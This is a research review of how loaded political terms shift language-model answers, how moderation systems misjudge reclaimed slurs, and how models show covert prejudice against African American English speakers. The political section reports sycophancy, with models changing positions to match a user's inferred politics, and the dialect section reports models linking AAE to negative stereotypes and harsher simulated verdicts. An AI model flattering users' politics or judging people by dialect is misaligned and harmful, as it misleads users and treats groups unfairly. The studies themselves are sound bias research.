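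The ratings have a similar problem. A model can consistently agree that immigrants are net contributors and that immigration lowers wages, but the scoring counts agreement with both claims as a shift. For the open models, agreement with both sides' claims accounted for 38% of the measured gap in ratings. The 1.14 figure is therefore weaker evidence of a framing effect than the 0.74 for terms.

### Agreement, presupposition and imitation

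The Ukraine pair could shift a model's answer in several ways. The model might infer from "Kiev regime" that the user sympathizes with Russia, and agree with her. It might accept the presupposition in "unprovoked invasion", which would make military aid easier to justify. Or it might continue in the style of texts that use the term, since articles about a "special military operation" seldom recommend arming Ukraine.

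A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the politics it infers the user holds. Accepting a presupposition is sycophantic only if the model would reject the claim when asked about it directly, but accepts it because the user seems to believe it. Imitating a type of text is not sycophancy, because the model isn't estimating what the user thinks. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call the shift toward the side whose terms the request uses "ideological mimicry" and leave its cause open.

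### What stated politics can reveal

If political terms affect a model's answers by revealing the user's politics, stating those politics outright should affect the answers at least as much. To measure the effect of stated politics, the researchers put short biographies before ordinary survey questions, varying the user's politics, race, gender, age and education. Stated politics had by far the largest effect in all eight models with usable data. The other details had little effect, so the models either inferred little about the user's politics from them or did not act on what they inferred.

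The comparison suggests that user inference isn't the whole explanation. A term is weaker evidence of someone's politics than her own statement, yet the terms moved ratings by at least 0.3 points more than stated politics did in Command A, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Of the open models, Qwen 3.6 27B responded most to stated politics and least to terms. Across the eight models, the two effects on ratings correlate at only about 0.24. The comparison is rough, though, because the biographies came before different questions than the terms did.

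Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions with different introductions, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They compared the models' answers with those of real voters on the 500 questions that most divide the American parties. With no introduction, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% after the conservative introduction and rose to between 85% and 93% after a progressive one.

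For 30 of these questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The models said the user wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% after the progressive introduction and 19% after the conservative one. These guesses shifted in the same direction as the models' own answers, as the user-inference account predicts.

A model could also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the only cause of the shift, partly because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right. They expected models with firm views to resist an instruction. But models playing a Republican would all end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would still move the most, and the pattern fits both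 explanations.

Agreeing with users also involves more than one tendency. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items. Some prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, some included a first-person opinion, and some did both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

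Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 10.3 points between users who stated right-wing and left-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 points between users described as right-wing and left-wing. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between the two user descriptions, and moved against the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to one kind of cue tended to be less sensitive to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76).

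The description sometimes outweighed the opinion when the two conflicted. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-wing view, Kimi K2.5's answers moved 6.9 points to the right, fitting a stereotype of the user instead of the view she had expressed. The judges agreed less about answers to these combined prompts, so the exact figure is uncertain. The prompts with descriptions also described the task as writing an analysis for a user with that background, which may have encouraged the model to tailor its answer.

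A loaded term such as "Kiev regime" might act as a cue to the model, either by marking the user as a member of a political group or by expressing an opinion about Ukraine's government.

### Verdicts inside neutral-looking phrases

The best support for the presupposition account comes from questions meant to be neutral. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two ways of writing political prompts. The first inserted a fixed phrase for each topic into templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote prompts modelled on real users' questions. The table shows how far GPT 5.4 mini's answers to the neutral prompts leaned, on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 2 (entirely one-sided).

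| Topic and type of request | Lean with template prompts | Lean with model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, information | 1.63 toward urgent action | 0.39 toward urgent action |
| Climate, opinion | 1.03 toward urgent action | 0.30 toward urgent action |
| Ukraine, information | 0.79 toward Ukraine | 0.06 toward Ukraine |
| Ukraine, opinion | 1.16 toward Ukraine | 0.26 toward Ukraine |

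Chalkidis attributes much of the difference to the inserted phrases. The Ukraine phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seemed to treat as implying that Russia was in the wrong. Human annotators made the same inference from similar phrases. But "invasion" is also accurate, so a softer word would not make the question more neutral.

When the template described the invasion as "justified", the user appeared to side with Russia, but the answers still leaned toward Ukraine, by 0.96 for information and 1.27 for opinion. The model therefore didn't simply agree with the user. This doesn't show that the word "invasion" caused the lean, because the model may just have rejected the claim that Russia was justified. The two sets of prompts also differ in style, not only in the inserted phrase.

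### The language of the question

Evidence for imitation comes mainly from changing a question's language. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 disputes, many of them in Asia and the Middle East. Translating the prompts into local languages changed the models' positions more than rewording the questions or adding arguments did. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

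Alali and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which is plausible if Greek and Turkish writing about the Aegean islands favours different sides. But a question in Turkish also suggests that the user is Turkish, and the recipe study found that models infer a user's enemies partly from the language of the request. Inferences about the user could therefore explain the result about as well as imitation of the training text.

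In 118 of 216 combinations of model and dispute, the model kept the same position under every version of the prompt. No change of prompt altered any model's position that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified or that Palestinians are oppressed.

Some changes of position may not be inconsistencies. For example, Alali and colleagues treat whether "the Palestinians" are entitled to their land and whether "the Israelis" are entitled to theirs as opposing questions, but someone who favours two states could say yes to both.

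### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies combines contested terms with stated politics. The most useful next test would be to give a model each matched pair three times: with no information about the user, after the user says she is liberal, and after she says she is conservative. If the terms affect answers because they reveal the user's politics, they should have much less effect once she has stated them.

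Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much less. Suppose half of users are liberal, 80% of liberals use one term, and 80% of conservatives use the other. With no other information, the user's choice of term puts the chance that she is liberal at either 80% or 20%, a difference of 60 points. Now suppose she says she is liberal, and this alone puts the chance at 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. The terms then change it much less:

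odds with the liberal term = 49 × 4 = 196 to 1, or about 99.5%

odds with the conservative term = 49 ÷ 4 = 12.25 to 1, or about 92.5%

The difference is now only 7 points. If the model's answer moves in proportion to its estimate of the user's politics, the terms should have about an eighth of their original effect.

To test presupposition, the researcher would state the disputed fact in both versions, for example by adding a sentence on how the war in Ukraine began. If the terms affect answers only by implying that fact, their effect should nearly disappear. If an effect remained after the researcher had stated both the fact and the user's politics, that would suggest imitation. The researcher could also quote the term from somebody else, as Atwell and colleagues did with opinions, because a quoted term reveals less about the user.

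Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest instead comparing versions of the same model at successive stages of training. If the effect appears before a model learns to act as an assistant, it would be hard to attribute to a learned habit of pleasing users.

### Developers' own tests

Developers also test how models respond to political language, although their tests do not isolate single terms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the border with Mexico covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

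OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on plain or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the earlier models. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, partly because users rarely ask slanted political questions.

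These results show how models handle heated political questions, but the five versions differ in substance as well as wording. The neutral question on family values is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" against having children. One version of GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A model is even-handed if its answers to both sides are similar in depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

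A model can score high on this measure and still mimic its users. If it took every user's side equally strongly, it would score as perfectly even-handed but show a very large effect on POLI-SHIFT. OpenAI's test would penalize it for "user escalation", echoing and amplifying the user's political stance. Anthropic's separate count of answers that acknowledge the opposing view is more relevant to mimicry. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

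### Which side pulls harder

In POLI-SHIFT, wording from the "pro" side moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, compared with 0.23 points for wording from the other side. The "pro" side was generally the one that liberal biographies also favoured, and both figures combine loaded terms and loaded claims. OpenAI likewise found that charged liberal prompts had the strongest pull. In Chalkidis's tests, GPT 5.4 mini mostly moved toward users' positions only when it already favoured them, as with more open immigration. The exception was AI adoption, where it moved toward both supporters and sceptics.

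Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse. The conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. They attribute this to a ceiling, since answers that already resemble Democrats' have little room to move left. Their highly partisan questions may have made the ceiling matter more. Naming a party is also a different cue from using its vocabulary.

The asymmetry in POLI-SHIFT may also come partly from its baseline, which uses different questions instead of neutral versions of the same ones. In the Ukraine pair, agreement counts as pro-side in both versions. A model that tends to agree with any statement would score higher on both, which would exaggerate the pro-side pull and hide some of the opposite pull. Comparing the matched terms directly avoids this problem.

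### Courtesy and different questions

People adjust how they speak to their listeners, and a model that uses the same terms as the user may only be polite or easy to follow. OpenAI's standard allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but the slant of the question should not change the model's reasoning, coverage or facts. The standard also treats putting the user's phrase in scare quotes as a fault, because it dismisses her view without arguing against it. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms where possible, which limits how far it should adopt the user's vocabulary.

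In the POLI-SHIFT results, political terms affected ratings more than free answers in nine of the ten models. Courtesy does not explain this well. If models were borrowing the user's words out of courtesy and judges were mistaking those words for political support, the effect should have been larger in the free answers, because a rating contains no vocabulary to borrow.

Taking sides is easier to defend when the user has asked for it. If a user asks for a speech against immigration, a one-sided speech is the correct response. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini took sides most clearly in writing tasks like this, and interprets this as following the user's instructions.

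The terms can also change the question, as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" do. An unprovoked invasion is a stronger reason for military aid than a conflict with an unspecified cause. The small effect for immigration fits this explanation, because the competing labels usually refer to the same people. The label also made little difference in a survey experiment on people. But topics differ in other ways, including how firm the models' views already are.

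This defence is weaker when the model already has the relevant facts. The user's choice of phrase doesn't change how the war in Ukraine began. A user who writes "special military operation" may need an extra sentence explaining why people dispute the term, but her wording is not a reason to change a recommendation on military aid.

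## Do models judge a slur by the word or by its use?

Like a political term, a slur reveals something about the person who writes it, but the same slur can express opposite attitudes. An outsider usually writes it out of contempt, while a member of the targeted group may write it with pride or affection. Many websites use models to decide which posts are harmful, and these models rely heavily on the word itself. They make some mistakes because they ignore the rest of the post. In other cases, the post doesn't show who wrote it, and even a careful human reader couldn't be sure whether it was harmful.

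### Why "I am a gay man" looked toxic

The problem first became clear with words that are not slurs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

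The training comments explain why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and about 9.6% of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule:

P(toxic | "gay") = (0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A comment containing "gay" was therefore more likely to be toxic than not. The classifier had learned a real pattern, but its training data had too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn when the pattern doesn't apply.

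Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such identity words harmlessly to the training data. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. On test sentences that differed only in the identity word, the rate of false alarms then varied about 29% less from word to word. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The classifier stayed about as accurate on ordinary comments, but much of the bias remained.

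Commercial moderation services still had the problem years later. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them in 2024, including OpenAI's and Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They replaced the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white", so mentioning a minority did not always raise the score.

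### Nine systems and three slurs

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many of its likely successors are language models that apply a policy written in plain language, and these models could in principle distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult.

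Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models judge a slur by the word or by its use in *Policy Over Purpose*. They gave Perspective and eight newer systems 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women. At least five members of the group targeted by the slur had labeled each post, deciding whether the slur was reclaimed if the author was assumed to belong to that group. By majority vote, the slur was reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

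A system that called every post reclaimed would therefore be right 59% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If a system and the annotators each called 59% of posts reclaimed, they would agree on about 52% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed on about 66%. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30.

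Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the f-word, it was above zero for some developers' models and below zero for others'. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 8B scored above zero, at 0.04.

The table compares the systems by their F1 score, which is high when a system finds most of the reclaimed posts and rarely mistakes a derogatory one for reclaimed. The last column shows what happened when the researchers supplied definitions of the two uses.

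| System | Built for | F1 on reclaimed posts | Effect of definitions on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General use | Highest of the general models | Higher |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Moderation | Slightly below GPT-4o | Higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General use | 0.01 below Llama Guard 3 | Lower |
| Llama Guard 3 | Moderation | 0.01 above Llama 3.1 8B | Cannot use them |
| Gemma 2 9B | General use | Among the lowest | Higher |
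| ShieldGemma | Moderation | Highest of the moderation systems | Higher (0.45 to 0.64) |
| WildLlama 7B | General use | Above WildGuard | Lower |
| WildGuard | Moderation | 0 | Cannot use them |
| Perspective API | Moderation | Near the bottom | Not tested |

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers built it to check requests to a chatbot, not posts like these, but a platform that used it to remove harmful posts would have removed every reclaimed one. Llama Guard 3 mostly put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category, hate. Most of these models date from 2024, and the strongest current ones may do better.

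Chance and Chang could not establish why the n-word produced the worst results. Models may have seen fewer clear examples of its reclaimed use, which occurs mainly in Black communities, whereas people in many groups use the b-word affectionately. The models' explanations fit this account, though they are weak evidence of the cause. Without prompting, the models mentioned LGBTQ people when discussing the f-word and women when discussing the b-word, but they referred vaguely to "communities" when discussing the n-word.

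### What definitions changed

The definitions clearly affected those explanations. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", became common in them. "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. The models repeated the definitions whichever way they decided, and they wrote less about features of the posts themselves, such as emoji or an affectionate tone.

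Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions. This fits Llama and WildLlama well, whose explanations used the new vocabulary while their decisions got worse. But decisions also changed substantially in the four systems that improved, where F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27.

The definitions may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt that contained them also told the general models and Omni-Moderation to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the original prompt didn't mention it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from giving the models the annotators' assumption. Testing a prompt with the assumption but no definitions would separate the two effects.

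ShieldGemma instead improved by becoming more lenient. It did not get much better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, so it would also miss more abuse. The model estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy, and the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average estimate then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13.

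### When community members disagree

These comparisons all treat the annotators' majority vote as correct. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the labels, report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that the annotators often disagreed. Between six and nine people labeled the posts for each slur. The table gives their agreement on four questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80.

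| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author is in the group? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Alpha can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the answers then vary so little. That may explain the −0.06, if most annotators wanted nearly every n-word post by an outsider reported. It doesn't explain the low figures in general, because only 11% to 13% of posts got the same answer from every annotator on whether the slur was reclaimed.

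Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. A trans interviewee considered the f-word a gay men's word, so they did not reclaim it. People disagreed this much even though they had similar professional backgrounds, as the researchers had recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers.

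Annotators agreed least about whether the n-word was reclaimed and most about the b-word. The systems' agreement with the majority vote followed the same order, with poor results for the n-word. If the majority label for an n-word post is close to random, even an excellent reader would score near zero. The audit therefore can't show how much of the gap between slurs comes from the models and how much from unreliable labels. WildGuard clearly fails either way, because it flags nearly everything and so doesn't distinguish between uses.

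The label also depends on who the annotators imagine wrote the post. When they assumed that the author belonged to the group, the majority judged the use reclaimed in 59% of the posts. When asked to assume nothing about the author, they called the use derogatory in 58.5% of their answers.

One alternative to a single correct label is the share of annotators who would want a post reported. Chance and colleagues compared this share with Perspective's score for the same post, and averaged the difference, ignoring its sign:

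| Assumed author | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what the annotators wanted if the author was an outsider, but far from what they wanted if the author was Black. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. Perspective in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it, which matters most for the n-word because its acceptability depends most on the speaker. If the newer systems do the same, this would help explain their results too, since the audit's labels assume that the author belongs to the group the slur targets.

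### Slang that isn't a slur

Classifiers can also mark community language as toxic when it contains no slur. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 queer slang terms, mostly from Reddit and the rest from subtitles and podcasts. One classifier marked 7.8% of the examples as toxic and another marked 31.2%.

Those overall rates are hard to interpret because the classifiers would also wrongly flag some ordinary Reddit sentences, so the results for individual terms are more revealing. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but expressions such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family" could score just as high. Many of these expressions come from drag communities and have historical ties to Black and Latino performers. Neither phrase insults anyone, so the classifiers may have learned to associate toxicity with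 the kind of text these phrases appear in, as Dixon's classifier did with "gay".

The 7.8% came from a classifier that developers use to filter training text for language models. If it removes harmless slang, models trained on the remaining text will have fewer chances to learn what the slang means. Veloso and colleagues tested only small models and classifiers, and didn't check whether this happens.

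### The case for caution

Whether people judge a post containing a slur as harmful depends heavily on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted different LGBTQ slurs into each of 109 tweets by non-binary users and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not. This gap is partly due to the study's definition of harm, since most of its criteria applied only to authors outside the group. A platform usually doesn't know who wrote a post, and letting abuse through hurts people too.

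Using those figures, let q be the chance that the author belongs to the group:

P(harmful) = 0.155 × q + 0.824 × (1 − q)

If q is 50%, about 49% of posts would be harmful. If missing a harmful post does twice as much damage as removing a harmless one, removal makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above one third, or q is below about 73%. A platform that knew nothing about the author could therefore reasonably remove the post, even though about half of such posts would be harmless.

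The right default also depends on what people post. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) uses Italian and Spanish posts containing LGBTQ-related terms. More than 80% of the uses of those terms were not reclaimed, but some of these were neutral, so the share of abusive uses was lower.

But reacting to words protects people less than this argument implies, because much abuse contains no slur. On a set of mostly indirect hateful statements, many of them machine-written, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Google's other moderation service missed 36% of the hateful statements but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. In their audit of the commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues also found that pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful statements get past OpenAI's service. Even when every post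 contained a slur, the two toxicity classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested caught at most 47% of the harmful posts by outsiders.

### When the post itself gives the answer

GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged many posts even when the text made the author's identity clear. In one tweet, for example, the author says that "some of us" in the group are bad at coding, and so is evidently a member. Dorn and colleagues tested the models separately on 464 posts of this kind. The reported error rates imply that only about 15 were harmful, and that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 280, including 14 of the harmful ones. When the researchers stated that the author was in the group and gave four worked examples, it flagged roughly 110, including 11 of the harmful ones. The model could make some use of the context, but didn't do so reliably without this help.

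Other posts are clear no matter who wrote them. Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because it used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur. It also gave a high score to a post that quoted slurs to condemn the people who use them. The annotators understood both posts, so a better model could avoid these mistakes without knowing anything about the author.

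No such fix works for a post that consists of the n-word and an exclamation that someone has "doubled down". Perspective gave it a score far higher than the share of annotators who would report it if its author were Black. Without that assumption about the author, a reader has almost no evidence of how the word is being used.

Knowing more about who wrote a post might help a model judge a slur. Tedeschini and Fasulo trained part of their system to infer from posts and profiles whether users had ties to the LGBTQ community. The system did no better than a simpler one that read the same posts and profiles without this step, and they acknowledge the risks to privacy and of stereotyping. Chance and colleagues oppose any prediction of writers' identities because it would support surveillance.

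Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers handle posts whose meaning depends on the speaker. Reviewers from the community would recognize the posts about cigarettes and the posts that quote insults. They would probably disagree on the shortest posts, as the annotators did, and the platform would still have to choose between silencing some members of the group and leaving some abuse online.

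## Do loaded words explain unfair treatment of dialect speakers?

Loaded words explain some of the unfairness, mainly in content moderation. African American English (AAE, also called AAVE) is a variety of English with consistent rules that many Black Americans speak. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly. Classifiers flag posts in AAE as offensive more often than other posts, partly because of swear words and reclaimed slurs. But language models also rate AAE speakers as less intelligent and less employable, and grammar and spelling alone are enough to trigger that kind of prejudice.

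### Offensive labels on harmless tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two large collections of tweets used to train hate-speech classifiers. In both, human raters were more likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it looked like AAE (correlations of 0.42 and 0.36). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white users. The second classifier's equivalent error rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

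The way researchers built the first collection may have contributed to this. They searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and raters labeled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. A rater who did not know AAE could easily mistake an affectionate use of such a term for an insult. The classifier would then learn the same mistake, much as an earlier one learned to associate the word "gay" with offensive language.

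Single words have a large effect in some of the paper's examples. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless, because "his ass" can mean "him". Since the classifier scores as profanity a word that is part of ordinary AAE grammar, researchers can't always separate the effect of profanity from the effect of dialect.

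Sap and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of dialect from that of loaded words. They identified African American English (AAE) by its vocabulary, so a tweet could count as AAE partly because it contained a swear word common among Black users. The gap in offensiveness scores was smaller in a separate set of tweets from users who had reported their own race. In that set, the first classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. For tweets sorted by dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. Sorting by vocabulary may have inflated the dialect gap, but many Black users also write tweets in standard English, which would make the gap by race smaller.

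Raters considered fewer AAE tweets offensive to someone when they were told the dialect. The share was 42.5% when they had no information about the author, and 33.1% when the task named the dialect and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Replacing the swear words

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effect of word choice from that of grammar. They trained two new classifiers on tweets from the same collections, then took about 6,000 AAE tweets containing swear words or slurs and replaced each of those words with a milder one of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word. The table combines the two harshest labels each classifier could give.

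| Classifier | Flagged before replacement | Flagged after replacement | Flagged among all 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (offensive or hateful) | 98.6% | 66.0% | 29.4% |
| Second (abusive or hateful) | 95.7% | 56.5% | 25.3% |

The replacements removed a third of the first classifier's flags and two-fifths of the second's. The second classifier's labels also became less severe, with "hateful" falling from 27.9% of the tweets to 5.5%. These figures may understate the effect of the words because the replacement often failed. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had both lost every swear word and kept their meaning.

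The edited tweets were still flagged about twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Leftover profanity could explain part of this. So could the subject matter, since people may swear more when writing about something unpleasant. The experiment included no tweets in standard English, so it can't show how much of the gap between dialects comes from swear words. Replacing these words would presumably help anyone who swears, and it would help AAE speakers more only if they use the words more often or more often use them harmlessly.

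To test grammar, Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction, including "finna" (about to) and "don't never". Tweets with these phrases were not flagged more often. The first classifier marked between 25% and 29% of each group as offensive, compared with 28% of all the tweets. This is weak evidence that grammar does not make flagging more likely, because every tweet in the comparison was likely to be AAE, and those without a listed phrase could still contain other features of the dialect. Some of the listed phrases also include slurs, so the test did not fully separate grammar from word choice.

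In 2023, Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment but not the grammar one. They could not recreate the original list of replacements for the swear words, so they built their own. They confirmed that tweets are flagged less without swear words, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the replacements. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but "a third" and "two-fifths" are rough figures.

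### The matched-guise method

A test of grammar needs the same message in both dialects. Sociolinguists do this with the matched-guise method, in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models. They took 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into standard English and put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared how likely the model was to continue with a particular word:

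association with AAE = average of log [P(word | AAE version) / P(word | standard version)]

A positive value means the model gives the word a higher probability after AAE than after the other dialect. The prompt never mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, found similar results, and reported both sets of results together.

The tests covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than any that Americans had chosen to describe Black people in experiments going back to 1933. Several models' top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

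The models also associated AAE speakers less with jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist, and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction for 68.7% of AAE tweets and 62.1% of standard ones. When the prompt specified that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE tweets and 22.8% of standard ones.

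The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives results for each model. GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of the AAE speakers and 35.3% of the others, a wider gap than the average. But GPT-3.5 showed no reliable link between dialect and job prestige. The trials show a bias because the dialect of a tweet is not evidence of a crime. However, they forced a choice between two words, so they do not predict what a model would do in a real court.

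In one of the preprint's five sample pairs, the AAE version contains the n-word where the standard version has "guy", so the two differ in more than grammar. If many of the 2,019 pairs are like this, some of the measured prejudice is a reaction to the slur rather than the grammar.

### Prejudice without a loaded word

Hofmann and colleagues therefore provide more useful evidence in a separate analysis of eight single features:

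- "be" for something habitual
- "finna" for something about to happen
- "been" where standard English has "has been" or "have been"
- leaving out "is" or "are"
- "ain't"
- "-in" for "-ing"
- "stay" for something that happens constantly
- leaving off the "-s" in a verb such as "walks"

For each feature, they measured how much more strongly the model associated AAE with old stereotypes about African Americans than with other adjectives:

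stereotype strength = average association of stereotypical adjectives − average association of the other adjectives

All eight features produced a stereotype score reliably above zero, though the scores varied a lot. Texts with more AAE features also produced stronger stereotypes. None of these features expresses contempt, emotion or a political view. A prejudiced listener may think less of someone for saying "finna" or for leaving off an "-s", which isn't a word, so prejudice against AAE does not require a loaded word.

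Models might instead respond negatively to all dialects, or to anything that resembles a mistake. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations with texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. Neither accounted for the results, so the models seem to have learned something specific about AAE. However, the single-feature analysis measured only adjectives, so it does not show that a missing "-s" would change the job or verdict a model chooses.

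Training against open racism did not remove this prejudice. Developers used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 but not its predecessor, GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models chose when African Americans were named improved from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives they associated with AAE stayed at about −1.1. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common training sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

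### Later models

The bias remains in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports ratings from 19 models. All 19 rated AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less employable. Eighteen rated the texts as more toxic, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. The results were less uniform when a name, rather than dialect, signaled race. The informality of tweets might partly explain the low scores for professional tone, but it would not justify lower ratings for intelligence.

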